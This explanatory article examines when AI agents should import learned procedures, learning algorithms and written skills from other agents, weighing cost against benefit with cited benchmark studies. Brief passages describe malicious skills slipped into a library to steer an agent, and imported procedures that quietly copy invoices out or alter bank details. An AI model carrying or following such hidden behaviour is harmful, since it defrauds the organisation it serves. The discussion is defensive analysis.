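# Sharing learned procedures between AI agents, and checking that an import serves the recipient

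## What it means to import a learned procedure

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal through a series of actions, such as reading a file, querying a database or queuing a payment. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, and other software carries out the model's commands. Most of an agent's abilities come from training or search, rather than being written by hand. In both, a computer tries many variations, scores each one and keeps what scores well. A *learned procedure* is a way of acting, or of learning, that training or search produced.

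Finding such a procedure can take a great deal of effort and copying it takes almost none, so agents and their developers have reason to share. The *donor* is the agent or developer that produced the procedure. The *recipient* is the agent that may adopt it, whether the agent itself or the people who run it make the decision. An *import* is the procedure the recipient takes, or the act of taking it. It can arrive as program code, written instructions, training data or the weights of a neural network. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) gives the example of several banks whose agents verify customers' identities by talking to applicants, reading their documents and looking them up in registries. One bank's agent can send another bank's agent a reusable procedure with open slots, and the receiving agent fills each slot with its own tool.

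The recipient doesn't have to learn the procedure itself, but the procedure it imports was shaped by another agent's objective. An *objective* is what an agent is trying to achieve, written where possible as a reward or score. Training keeps whatever raises the score, including shortcuts, and a copied procedure retains those shortcuts when an agent with a different objective uses it.

Suppose a company runs an agent that processes supplier invoices: it matches each one to a purchase order, checks the amount and the bank details, and queues the payment. The company wants to pay the right supplier the right sum, and only once. Another firm offers a procedure that its own agent learned while being rewarded only for speed. The procedure may be fast because it looks up all the purchase orders in one query, which the company would welcome. It may also be fast because it never compares a new invoice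 with those already paid, a check that rewarding only speed would tend to remove.

### Learning, and learning to learn

In ordinary machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model over many examples of one task until the model performs it well. In *meta-learning*, an outer process tries many learning methods and keeps those that learn well. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) follows Tom Schaul and Jürgen Schmidhuber in defining a meta-learning algorithm as one that uses experience to change the learning method itself, so that the changed learner learns more from further experience than the original would.

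Researchers call the two levels the inner and outer loops. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses ω for the settings of the learning method and θᵢ for what the method learns on task *i*. Given ω, the inner loop searches for the θᵢ with the smallest error on that task's training examples. The outer loop searches for the ω that leads to the smallest error on test data across all the tasks. For invoices, an inner loop might learn one supplier's layout from twenty samples. The outer loop would compare ways of learning layouts across hundreds of suppliers and keep the one that works best on a new supplier.

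A donor can therefore share either what it has learned or the procedure that produces such results. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this distinction for agents that learn from rewards. Ordinary training yields a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, while meta-training yields the algorithm that produces policies. The same distinction appears in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) for agents built on language models. The inner loop improves one worker agent's harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and limits its actions. The outer loop changes the improvement procedure so that the next worker improves faster, whatever its task.

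The distinction matters to a recipient because the outer loop has an objective too. The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) says this objective could be how well the inner algorithm's results carry over to new cases, or how quickly it learns. A company that imports a finished invoice procedure gets one set of habits, but if it imports a way of learning invoice procedures, the donor's outer objective affects everything its agent learns from then on.

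### Programs passed through speech

The idea that one mind can run on computation another has already done owes much to the computer scientist Eric Baum. Baum (2004), in *What is Thought?*, argued that a mind is the execution of a program and that evolution produced the program's core, which is encoded in DNA. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the book's very rough estimate that evolution ran through 10^35 creatures on the way to human beings. Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, cited another author's figure of some 10^44. These figures differ by nine orders of magnitude, so neither is much use as a measurement, but on either one no individual could repeat evolution's search.

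According to Baum, children learn language quickly because their genes already bias them toward the right computational modules, so they only have to learn the words that label these modules and the grammar that relates them. People also "pass along programs through speech", and each generation builds new modules on top of those it received. Baum thought that this extra programming accounts for most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence, and told a NASA colloquium in November 2004 that humans had been accumulating it for millennia.

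Baum compared the way a sentence conveys a program to the way a genome codes for a limb. The genome specifies the bones concisely, and muscles, nerves and blood vessels then grow to fit, so it needs no separate plan for each muscle and nerve. Similarly, a sentence or two can grow into a detailed procedure in the listener's mind because the listener already has the modules that the words call up. This lets people communicate procedures in few words, but the same words are of little use to a listener who lacks the modules. People also don't see inside the modules they use. Baum compared this to opening Microsoft Word, where users know why they want the program and what it should do but have little idea of its code. A recipient of a learned procedure is often in the same position.

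Baum's theory has had a mixed reception. Bayesian Investor Blog's *Book Review* (2004) found the chapters on the evolution of intelligence excellent and the arguments about language strong, though not conclusive. Laakso, in *What Is Thought?*, a review that shares the book's title, complained that Baum does not analyse the notion of a module and wrongly presents an innate gift for language as the consensus among linguists. Most of this criticism concerns the theory's account of inheritance. It does not undermine the claim that people hand procedures to one another, which the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes has since taken further. Heyes argues that imitation, the reading of other minds and language itself are "cognitive gadgets", which people acquire through social learning and which were shaped by cultural evolution, not genetic evolution. Imitation is a way of learning, so if Heyes is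 right, people have long passed on learning methods as well as finished skills.

None of these donors is neutral. Baum described the self as a manifestation of the interest of the genes, and a person who passes on a procedure in speech has purposes too. Importing a procedure may still save the recipient enough to be worthwhile, so the decision is partly a matter of calculation.

### When an import pays

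Let *N* be the number of future tasks on which the recipient will use the import, and *g* the average gain per task, in money and by the recipient's own reckoning. Let *c* be the cost of testing the import and *h* the harm to expect from it, meaning the probability of harm times its size. Importing pays when

**N × g > c + h**

Suppose the company expects 1,000 more invoices and would gain $0.50 on each. Testing costs $10. The company estimates a 1% chance that the procedure does $5,000 of damage, so *h* is $50. Learning an equally good procedure from scratch would cost $2,000. These numbers are invented.

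| Choice | Gain over 1,000 invoices | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import the procedure | $500 | $10 testing + $50 expected harm | +$440 |
| Learn one afresh | $500 | $2,000 | −$1,500 |
| Carry on as before | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The import pays for itself after 120 invoices, compared with 4,000 for learning from scratch. It remains worthwhile as long as the chance of the $5,000 loss is below 9.8%. With *h* at $50, no further test can be worth more than $50, so the company should also limit its testing.

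The same trade-off appears in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987), which describes PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that learned rules to guide its own search. The benefits of these rules had to outweigh the total time spent checking whether each one applied. A system that accumulates learned knowledge can therefore end up slower than it started, which researchers came to call the utility problem. In the inequality above, overhead of this kind is deducted from *g*.

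In recent measurements of language-model agents, some learned procedures broke even after a handful of uses and others never did. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, had agents turn their repeated reasoning about database questions into fixed scripts, and compared the reasoning saved with the resources needed to admit, monitor and maintain the scripts. Counted in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, a script broke even after 7 uses when it replaced the model that planned most and after 53 when it replaced the one that planned least. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMOO*, improved sets of skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task requires them. Improving the set for one software task cost between $1.76 and $13.73, and cheaper runs recovered that money after between 5 and 682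 reuses, with a median of 45.

The number of tasks, *N*, can alone decide whether a procedure is worth its cost. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one set of machine-written skills cut costs by 22.32%, but by only 2.70% after including the expense of writing them, spread over the 300 tasks in the trial. Over 3,000 tasks, that expense would fall below 2% of the baseline cost. These figures mostly reflect the cost of creating a procedure. An importer pays for testing instead, so importing can make sense when there are too few tasks to justify learning the procedure from scratch.

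A large *N* does not help if *g* is zero or negative. On a subset of 12 tasks in *EvoClawBench* (2026), runs that reused a skill were no cheaper than runs without one, so no amount of reuse could recover the upfront cost. The skills that Gong and colleagues started from made results worse. Averaged over 16 tasks with a single model, agents passed 14% of runs at $0.89 each with the skills and 21% at $0.64 each without them. When an import does help, it tends to do so by preventing mistakes. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent filed a change request in office software. Without a stored skill, it failed twice to find where the system kept the permitted values for one field, then failed once to submit the form. With the skill, it needed five steps and $0.34, compared with eight steps and $0.51 without it.

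The weakest term is *h*, because the example treats harm as a single event, but a flaw in a procedure can recur every time the same circumstances do. One of Weber and Taneja's scripts was asked how many support tickets in the "product" category had been resolved. It searched for a category named "product-category" and returned 0 without signalling an error, when the answer was 19. A fixed script will repeat that mistake whenever the question comes up. If the invoice procedure misdirected one payment in 5,000 and lost $5,000 each time, the expected harm would be $1 per invoice against a gain of $0.50. Each additional invoice would then add an expected net loss of $0.50.

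### Three questions for the recipient

A recipient has to find out three things about an import before it can fill in *g* and *h*. Evidence about one of them is little help in judging the others.

**Does it work in my setting?** The company's invoices may arrive as scans where the donor's came as structured files, or its agent may have fewer steps in which to finish. In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) had a strong model write skills for weaker ones and found that which advice helps depends on the model receiving it. An instruction to verify every intermediate result helps an agent that loses track of its work, but it makes an agent that already checks too much run out of steps. When two of the weaker models exchanged skill libraries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 79.2% of tasks with no skills, 93.3% with its own and 83.3% with the other model's, so the borrowed library gave it less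 than a third of the gain it got from its own.

Instructions can also leave out steps the recipient needs. *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes skills that succeed with a strong agent because it adds inspection and checking steps that the text doesn't mention and a weaker agent doesn't add. *SkillGen* (2026) reports on 120 pairings in which one model used a skill written from another's experience. In 42% of them, the model using the skill gained more than five percentage points, and in 30% it did worse than with no skill.

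An imported procedure can run perfectly and still improve something the recipient hardly cares about. Gong and colleagues logged nine changes that added skills to a set. All nine cut both cost and running time, and none raised the share of tasks the agent got right. The log was filtered, so these results don't show what adding skills does in general, but they do show that a change can improve one measure without improving another. A donor that scored speed would have kept all nine. The invoice company measures correct payments, so that donor's results would be nearly irrelevant to it, and it would have to score the procedure again by its own objective.

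**Does it do anything else?** A procedure that runs well and pays the right suppliers faster might still copy each invoice to an outside address, or change one supplier's bank details in December. A score for speed would not show either problem. A score for correct payments would not show the copying, and would show the changed bank details only from December. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), a study of how agents reuse skills from their own past tasks, notes that an adversary who slipped malicious skills into a library could steer an agent through the same mechanism that makes useful skills work. It leaves detecting malicious skills to later research.

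The company can estimate the $0.50 fairly well from a trial on a few dozen of its own invoices, though *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) cautions that such evidence needs rechecking whenever the agent or the skill changes. The trial reveals very little about the 1%, because a procedure with a rare or deliberately concealed fault would probably pass it.

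## Passing on a learning algorithm

The invoice company could estimate its gain from a short trial because a finished procedure processes invoices from the first day. A learning algorithm does nothing until the recipient trains an agent with it. Suppose a donor's outer loop has found a good way of learning new suppliers' layouts. The donor freezes that method, discards the agents used to test it, and shares only the method. The company has to supply an untrained agent, its own invoices, a score, computing time and usually a few settings, such as how much the agent should change at each step.

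How widely the method works depends largely on the donor's search. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, distinguishes few-shot learners, which adapt very quickly to tasks like those they trained on, from general-purpose learning algorithms, which work across very different tasks, as human-designed ones usually do. A few-shot learner can be fast because it has absorbed facts about one family of tasks. For example, a method that has learned to expect totals at the bottom right of the page would learn most suppliers' layouts quickly but struggle with the others.

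### Curiosity as a short program

The easiest learning method to inspect is a program short enough to read. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, searched for programs that make a reinforcement learning agent explore. Such an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. It can settle too early on the first behavior that brings a reward, so researchers often add an artificial reward for exploring, which the programs found by this search generate.

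The agent's own learning algorithm stayed fixed. A curiosity module *C* sat between the agent and its environment, read each step's state, action and true reward *r*, and passed on a substitute reward *r̂*. The inner loop trained the agent to maximise *r̂*. The outer loop looked for the module whose agents collected the most true reward over a lifetime of *T* steps, averaged over environments:

**find the C that maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]**

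Each program combined at most seven building blocks, such as small neural networks, memory buffers and nearest-neighbour look-ups. After the team removed duplicates and programs that could not work, about 52,000 remained. Testing them all in demanding environments would have taken decades of processor time, so the team began the search in a small grid-shaped room that needed less computation, and scored each program by the number of different cells its agent visited. They predicted which programs would do well from their building blocks, tried about 26,000 and stopped weak runs early. This took 13 days of graphics processor (GPU) time.

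The winner, FAST, has five blocks. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the state that followed. It then compares the network's predictions for the states before and after each step, and rewards the agent when they differ a lot. Because the network ends up imitating the agent's policy, this rewards the agent for moving between situations in which it would act differently.

Programs like FAST can move to new environments because the language doesn't fix the form of the input. The same program builds an image-reading network when states are pictures and a simpler network when they are lists of numbers. Alet and colleagues tested the 16 best programs from the grid on two simulated robots, an ant and a hopper. On the ant, the interval for their average score was 67.5 to 80.0, compared with 67.4 to 98.8 for three published human designs and −95.3 to −39.9 for trivial bonuses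 such as a constant or random noise. The programs therefore roughly matched the human designs on a robot that wasn't used in the search. The search also has to be run only once, so its 13 GPU-days come to about 19 GPU-minutes per recipient if 1,000 recipients share the programs.

Reading the program helps a recipient to spot a conflict with its own objective. Alet and colleagues ran a second search, on a lunar landing game, for a formula to mix the curiosity bonus *i* with the true reward. When *i* is small, the result is approximately

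**r̂ ≈ i² + (1 − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r**

The recipient's own reward has no weight at the start of the agent's life, when *t* is 0, and reaches full weight only at the end. That is fine in a game, but the invoice company would not want an agent that spends its first weeks making unusual payments to see what happens. The company could find the schedule in the formula and change it. If the same schedule were inside a neural network, the company would have to infer the problem from the agent's behaviour.

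Short programs can still be obscure. Three of the top 16 belonged to a second family that the team could not understand at first glance, and the team thanks a colleague in the acknowledgements for an idea about what it computes.

### Learned update rules

Most shared learning algorithms are neural networks, which nobody can read in this way. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes an early example called VSML (Variable Shared Meta Learning). An ordinary network stores what it has learned in its weights, and a human-designed rule called backpropagation works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. VSML replaces each weight with a tiny network that has its own memory. These tiny networks pass predictions forward and errors backward, updating their memories as they go. They all share one set of parameters, which holds the learning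 rule, while their memories hold what the rule has learned.

The outer loop varied about 2,400 shared parameters and scored them by the total prediction error over a series of examples, starting each time from random memories. In an older design, a single network of *N* neurons stored what it learned in *N* activations but its rule in roughly *N*² parameters, which left ample room to memorise the training tasks and little room to learn new ones. VSML reversed these proportions, since its memories held about 257,200 numbers. Kirsch and Schmidhuber found that a rule learned on some datasets still worked on others, for example when moved from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing. That is a modest jump, since both datasets consist of small greyscale images in ten classes.

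DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, applied the idea to reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. The team published the method in *Nature* and describes it on the project's page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Each agent outputs its policy along with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A meta-network takes these outputs and the agent's rewards as input, and determines how the agent should change its policy and predictions. The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, trains with the same meta-network. The outer loop measures how well the agents perform, computes what small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and makes that change. Once the search ends, the meta-network stays fixed and new agents train with it from scratch.

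Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari games to find one rule, Disco57, and tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search to find Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including environments not used in the search, and also worked for much larger agents. DeepMind released the weights of Disco103 under an open licence.

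A recipient can thus download the result of a very large computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that producing Disco103 took 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best version after roughly 34 billion steps of play.

Gaspard also tested the frozen Disco103 in a much smaller setting, training five new agents per game for 4 million steps each. Gaspard compared their average scores with those of DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm, and of a DiscoRL-style rule with random, untrained weights. Higher scores are better.

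| Game | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| Lunar Lander | −184.6 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Q*bert | 160.8 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two games out of six. The most surprising result is Breakout, where Disco103 barely improved on random weights even though DeepMind had used that game in its search for the rule. DeepMind's agents saw the screen, used large networks and trained for up to 200 million steps, while Gaspard's read the console's 128 bytes of memory and used small networks. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered, and an unsuitable step size could also explain the result. A recipient therefore can't assume that the rule will work, even on a game used to find it.

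### Optimizers outside their training range

Training a neural network requires an optimizer, the rule that turns an error signal into a change to each weight. AdamW and Muon are widely used hand-designed optimizers. A learned optimizer replaces the hand-designed formula with a small neural network. An outer training loop varies this small network and scores each version by how well other networks train with it.

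VeLO, a learned optimizer from 2022, shows that a large search doesn't guarantee an optimizer that works widely. Its search took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million parameters, and that game-playing agents trained with it got stuck at low scores. They found their own optimizer, Celo2, in 4.5 GPU-hours, using four 8×8-pixel image classification tasks. It then trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its search, and was competitive with AdamW.

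Celo2 generalised further than its predecessor, Celo, partly because its donors passed on less. Celo had also learned a schedule for the size of the steps, and it failed on large tasks. Celo2 learns only the update itself, rescales it to a standard size and leaves the recipient to choose the step size. In most of their tests, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes and reported the best result. Celo2 also uses human-designed components, including a mathematical operation from Muon, so its results aren't due only to the learned part.

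The donor's choice of score also affects how the optimizer behaves. VeLO's developers scored it on the error at the end of training, and the recipient must specify the length of training in advance. In one image-recognition test, the network's weights followed an unusual path to a low final error. Celo2, which was scored on the average error throughout training, reached VeLO's final error in about half the steps. A recipient who stops a VeLO run early gets a network from a stage of training that the outer loop never scored.

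Learned optimizers often fail when training lasts longer than it did in the search. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trace this to accumulating errors. Let εₙ be the optimizer's error at step *n*, and C(n, m) a factor for how that error carries forward to step *m*. The network's distance from its ideal state at step *m* is then approximately

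**C(0, m) × ε₀ + C(1, m) × ε₁ + … + C(m−1, m) × ε₍m−1₎**

Searches for a learned optimizer normally restart from a random network, so they cover the early steps of training much more than the later, more fragile ones. Huang and colleagues restarted many runs from saved later points instead, and had the optimizer imitate a human-designed one at first to keep the search stable. In a test that trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, an older learned optimizer, small_fc, reached 32.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. The same small_fc design reached 75.2% after the new search, so a recipient who examined only the design could not have told the failed version from the successful one.

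Huang and colleagues still found limits. Muon did better on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and their learned optimizers were less robust to changes in model size than strong human designs. The learned optimizers also needed other training settings to change. Image classifiers usually train on randomly distorted copies of their pictures, and AdamW worked best with four distortions at a time, while the learned optimizers worked best with six. With four, they tended to fit the training pictures too closely. Someone who swapped only the optimizer would therefore have underestimated the imported one.

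### Procedures that improve agents

A language-model agent can also improve by rewriting its own software, and a donor can share this method of learning. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent repeatedly edits its own code. The system tests each new version and keeps an archive of versions that later edits can start from. The DGM raised its score on a set of 50 coding tasks from 0.140 to 0.380. The step that analyzes past results and generates instructions for what to improve is written by hand and never changes. This design works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, but an agent that gets better at another task, such as reviewing papers, may not.

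In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including its own code. The underlying language model stayed frozen. In the main experiments, the rules for scoring versions and choosing which to build on also stayed fixed.

The team ran the system five times, for 100 iterations each, on two jobs at once: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. Median scores on unseen tests rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 for robots. The team then picked one hyperagent from each run, favouring those whose descendants had improved a lot within few generations, and moved the whole program to the new job of grading solutions to Olympiad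 mathematics problems.

To measure how well a meta agent produces better task agents, Zhang and colleagues defined *imp@k*, short for improvement at *k*. The meta agent generates up to *k* new task agents, and a separate validation set determines which is best. Then

**imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent**

They set *k* at 50 and kept the meta agent fixed, so these runs "without self-improvement" measure only the skill it had at the start. The controls started from the original agent or from agents that the DGM had produced on the same two jobs. Each figure is the median of five runs.

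| What moved to maths grading | System used, with meta agent fixed | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Nothing | Hyperagents | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Whole agent from the DGM | DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.010 |
| Whole hyperagent | Hyperagents | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Meta agent only | Hyperagents | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Task agent only | Hyperagents | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |

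The meta agent accounts for almost all of the benefit. In the earlier runs it had learned general habits that are as useful for grading mathematics as for reviewing papers, such as tracking scores across versions and keeping notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, it recorded that a change to the paper reviewer had overcorrected, because the new version accepted 94% of papers and was 52% accurate, compared with 61% for an earlier version.

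The DGM had no comparable procedure to pass on. The original version scored a median of 0.0 on both of the first two jobs, so the researchers rewrote its instruction step by hand for each one. The rewritten version reached 0.590 on papers and 0.348 on robots, and those runs produced the DGM agents used in the transfer test. But the DGM could not edit the instruction step, which directed the improvement, so the runs could not generalize it beyond the two jobs.

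Part of the gain to 0.630 may come from fixing the answer format. The starting agents scored zero on maths grading, and the original agent did so because it did not give its answers in the required format. An existing human-designed grader scored 0.670 on the same test. When Zhang and colleagues let the system run for 200 iterations with self-improvement switched on, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 from the original agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The import made a great difference to a recipient with 50 attempts and a fixed meta agent, but it has not been shown to help much when the recipient can learn the procedure itself over a longer run.

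### Why a learning algorithm is harder to judge

A recipient can test a finished skill by trying it on a task and looking at the result, but this reveals almost nothing about a learning algorithm. When first tried on maths grading, the hyperagents and the agents from the DGM both had median scores of 0.0. It took 50 rounds of generating and testing new agents to show that one group was valuable and the other worthless.

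The recipient also has to train for long enough. Gaspard searched for a new DiscoRL-style rule using sixteen randomly generated games, then tried the result on Acrobot, in which an agent swings a jointed arm up to a target. After 500,000 steps the average score was −499, so the agents almost always ran out of time. After 4 million steps, four out of five agents had learned to reach the target. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained pairs of agents to navigate together. Disco103 trailed MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm, after about 131,000 steps but led it after about 1.05 million.

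Luck adds to the difficulty. With the same rule on Space Invaders, three of Gaspard's agents scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34. A recipient who trained only one agent could have seen either result, so it needs to train several with the import and several with its current method. Gaspard's search used 224.8 million steps, and testing the resulting rule on six games with five agents each took another 120 million. In the inequality N × g > c + h, the testing term *c* can therefore approach the compute needed to find a small rule afresh, though for something like Disco103 it remains a tiny fraction.

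Even a careful trial tests the rule only on the tasks it includes, and the rule is biased towards the tasks the donor used to select it. Gaspard's generated games lasted exactly 128 steps and gave a reward at every step. On four such games that the search had not used, agents trained with the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, but they fell short of DQN on all six human-designed games. Gaspard suggests that the generated games may have offered too few examples of planning far ahead, but too short a search could also explain the weaker results. An invoice-learning method could have a similar bias. If its donor scored it on accuracy after twenty samples, the search would favour methods that settle on a layout early, and the company might not notice until a supplier changed its form.

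A team's score can hide one agent's poor result. DeepMind searched for Disco103 using agents that learned alone, and Luo and Li tested it with partners that were also learning. In the shorter navigation runs, the team's score rose by 1.066, but when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.119 lower than at the start. The partner's learning had hidden a decline in the agent's own skill. In a cooking game, though, Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for MAPPO, so the search with lone agents had not made it unsuitable for teamwork in general.

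Even when the rule's parameters are frozen, Luo and Li point out, the agent's policy, its stored experience and the rule's own working memory all continue to change. Two recipients can therefore install identical files and end up with agents that behave differently. Each recipient has to test the agent it has trained, and test it again after further training.

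## Passing on written skills

An agent can read a written skill and use it on its next task without any training. Skills are also easy to publish. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million of them in public collections. The invoice company could install one in minutes, but it is harder to say whether it would help, because different models do different things with the same text.

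### What the folder contains

*Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes the usual format, which the AI company Anthropic introduced and published as an open specification. Each skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents, but 60% of the about 767,000 skills that Li and colleagues downloaded consisted of a single file.

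Agents load skills in stages to save space in the context, the text a model can process at once. When a session begins, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill. If it judges that a task matches a description, it reads that skill's instructions, which should stay below about 500 lines. It opens reference documents only when the instructions point to them and the task needs them. It usually runs scripts without reading them, so only their output enters the context. An agent with 50 skills therefore starts with about 5,000 tokens of names and descriptions, however large the skill folders are.

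The description determines whether the model opens the skill. "Handles invoices" is too vague. "Matches supplier invoices to purchase orders; use when an invoice arrives or a supplier asks about a payment" states what the skill does and when to use it. Even with a good description, the model may overlook the skill, or open it and skip a step, and no error message will appear. Destefanis therefore recommends putting any step that must always happen into a hook, a command that the agent's software runs at a fixed point and that can block an action. If the invoice company wants every payment compared with past payments, it needs a hook, because the model could skip even a firmly worded instruction in a skill.

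Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define a skill more abstractly as four parts:

**S = (C, π, T, R)**

*C* is the condition under which the skill applies, *π* the policy for choosing each action, *T* the condition for stopping and *R* the interface through which an agent or program calls the skill. A program can state all four exactly. A SKILL.md file states most of them in prose, so the recipient must decide what counts as a matching purchase order, or when it has checked enough.

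### Distilling a skill from past attempts

People write many skills by hand, but a model can also distil one from records of an agent's work. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, used a deliberately simple method. An agent attempts a set of training tasks. A second model, the extractor, reads the record of one attempt at a time and lists what worked and what went wrong. It then merges these lists in groups, removing duplicates and reconciling contradictions, until one list remains, and turns that list into a skill. The agent then attempts new tasks with the skill and without it. The average difference is the skill's *lift*:

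**lift = score with the skill − score without it**

The team varied the mix of successful and failed attempts used to distill skills in three fields. Skills distilled from failures alone did worst in all three. The best mix was mostly successes for spreadsheets and mostly failures for a simulated household game, where the failures revealed invalid actions and dead ends.

More elaborate systems repeat the process many times. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, have one model keep notes on recurring problems while another reads the notes and proposes a change to a single skill. The system then tries the changed skill on a separate set of validation tasks, and keeps the change only if

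**validation score with the change > best validation score so far**

The system keeps the notes even when it rejects the change. In the household game, the first proposed skill, on acting toward a goal, failed to raise the score. The next proposal, made with that failure on record, was a concrete rule never to return an item to the place it came from, and the system accepted it. Much of the benefit came from the notes. Across four benchmarks, the model Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 40.4% with no skill, 48.7% with skills evolved without the notes and 63.7% with skills evolved from them.

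In *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also move repeated steps out of the text and into linked programs, so a patch can correct a few lines of code without changing the advice around them. With three models, their method scored 2.8 to 4.5 points higher than the best text-only method they tried.

In both systems the donor chooses the validation score, so a donor that measured only speed could produce a skill with the advice "don't look up past payments".

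### Do skills help at all?

The best-known evidence comes from SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in eight fields that Li and colleagues selected from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. Each task comes with realistic data, a set of skills and a *verifier*, a program that scores the result, here as a pass or a fail. The skills must cover a class of problems without giving away the answer to the specific task, and the task instructions don't specify which skill to use. The team ran every task three times with skills and three times without, in 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness.

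In the latest version of the benchmark, skills raise the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. In an earlier version, which Jiang and colleagues cite, the average gain was 16.2 points.

Skills helped most with specialised procedures that seldom appear in models' training data. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. One task asked agents to identify stations at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without a skill, agents improvised their statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the standard method, a probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses, and gave the function calls for it. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

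Skills that agents wrote for themselves had the opposite effect. A model studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. Li and colleagues tested three configurations, and pass rates fell 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points below those of agents with no skill at all. (The earlier version reported a loss of 1.3 points.) Bad advice explains only part of the loss, because in ten of twelve runs that the team audited with two of the harnesses, the agent never opened or mentioned the new skill. In another run, writing the skill used up all the time for the task. When an agent did use its own skill, it could repeat a confident mistake. For example, one skill wrongly gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent's estimate of the object's mass was out by a factor of a thousand. This example is doubtful, though, because the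 team later changed the verifier to accept millimetres too.

These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so the result isn't evidence against skills distilled from experience. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of skill on spreadsheet and table tasks. A skill that a model wrote from task descriptions alone lowered Gemma4-31B's average score from 48.9% to 45.2%, although it raised the scores of two other models. Skills distilled from attempts raised the scores of all three models.

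Expert skills can also do harm. On 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell when agents had them, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues found that these skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, displaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken, or steered it to a tool it could not debug. The instructions were usually correct in principle, but they gave a single procedure with no guidance on when to avoid it or what to do if it failed.

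*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. It paired each of 98 public software engineering skills with a real code repository. A model read each skill, wrote ten requirements that the skill should help with, and turned them into automatic checks. Agents in four configurations attempted each requirement once with the skill and once without. On average, they passed 76.6% of the checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. Four skills helped overall, two did harm, and 92 had no statistically significant effect.

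A skill with "no significant effect" may still have a real one, because the test checks only whether its ten results lean one way more consistently than chance would produce, and ten results can easily be too few to detect a real difference. The 92 skills in this group include one for the testing tool Vitest that raised the score by an average of 10.1 points. The six significant results also need caution, because chance alone could produce up to about five among 98 skills at a 5% threshold. The most harmful skill is harder to dismiss, because it lowered the score by at least 16 points in each of the four configurations.

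### Why the two benchmarks disagree

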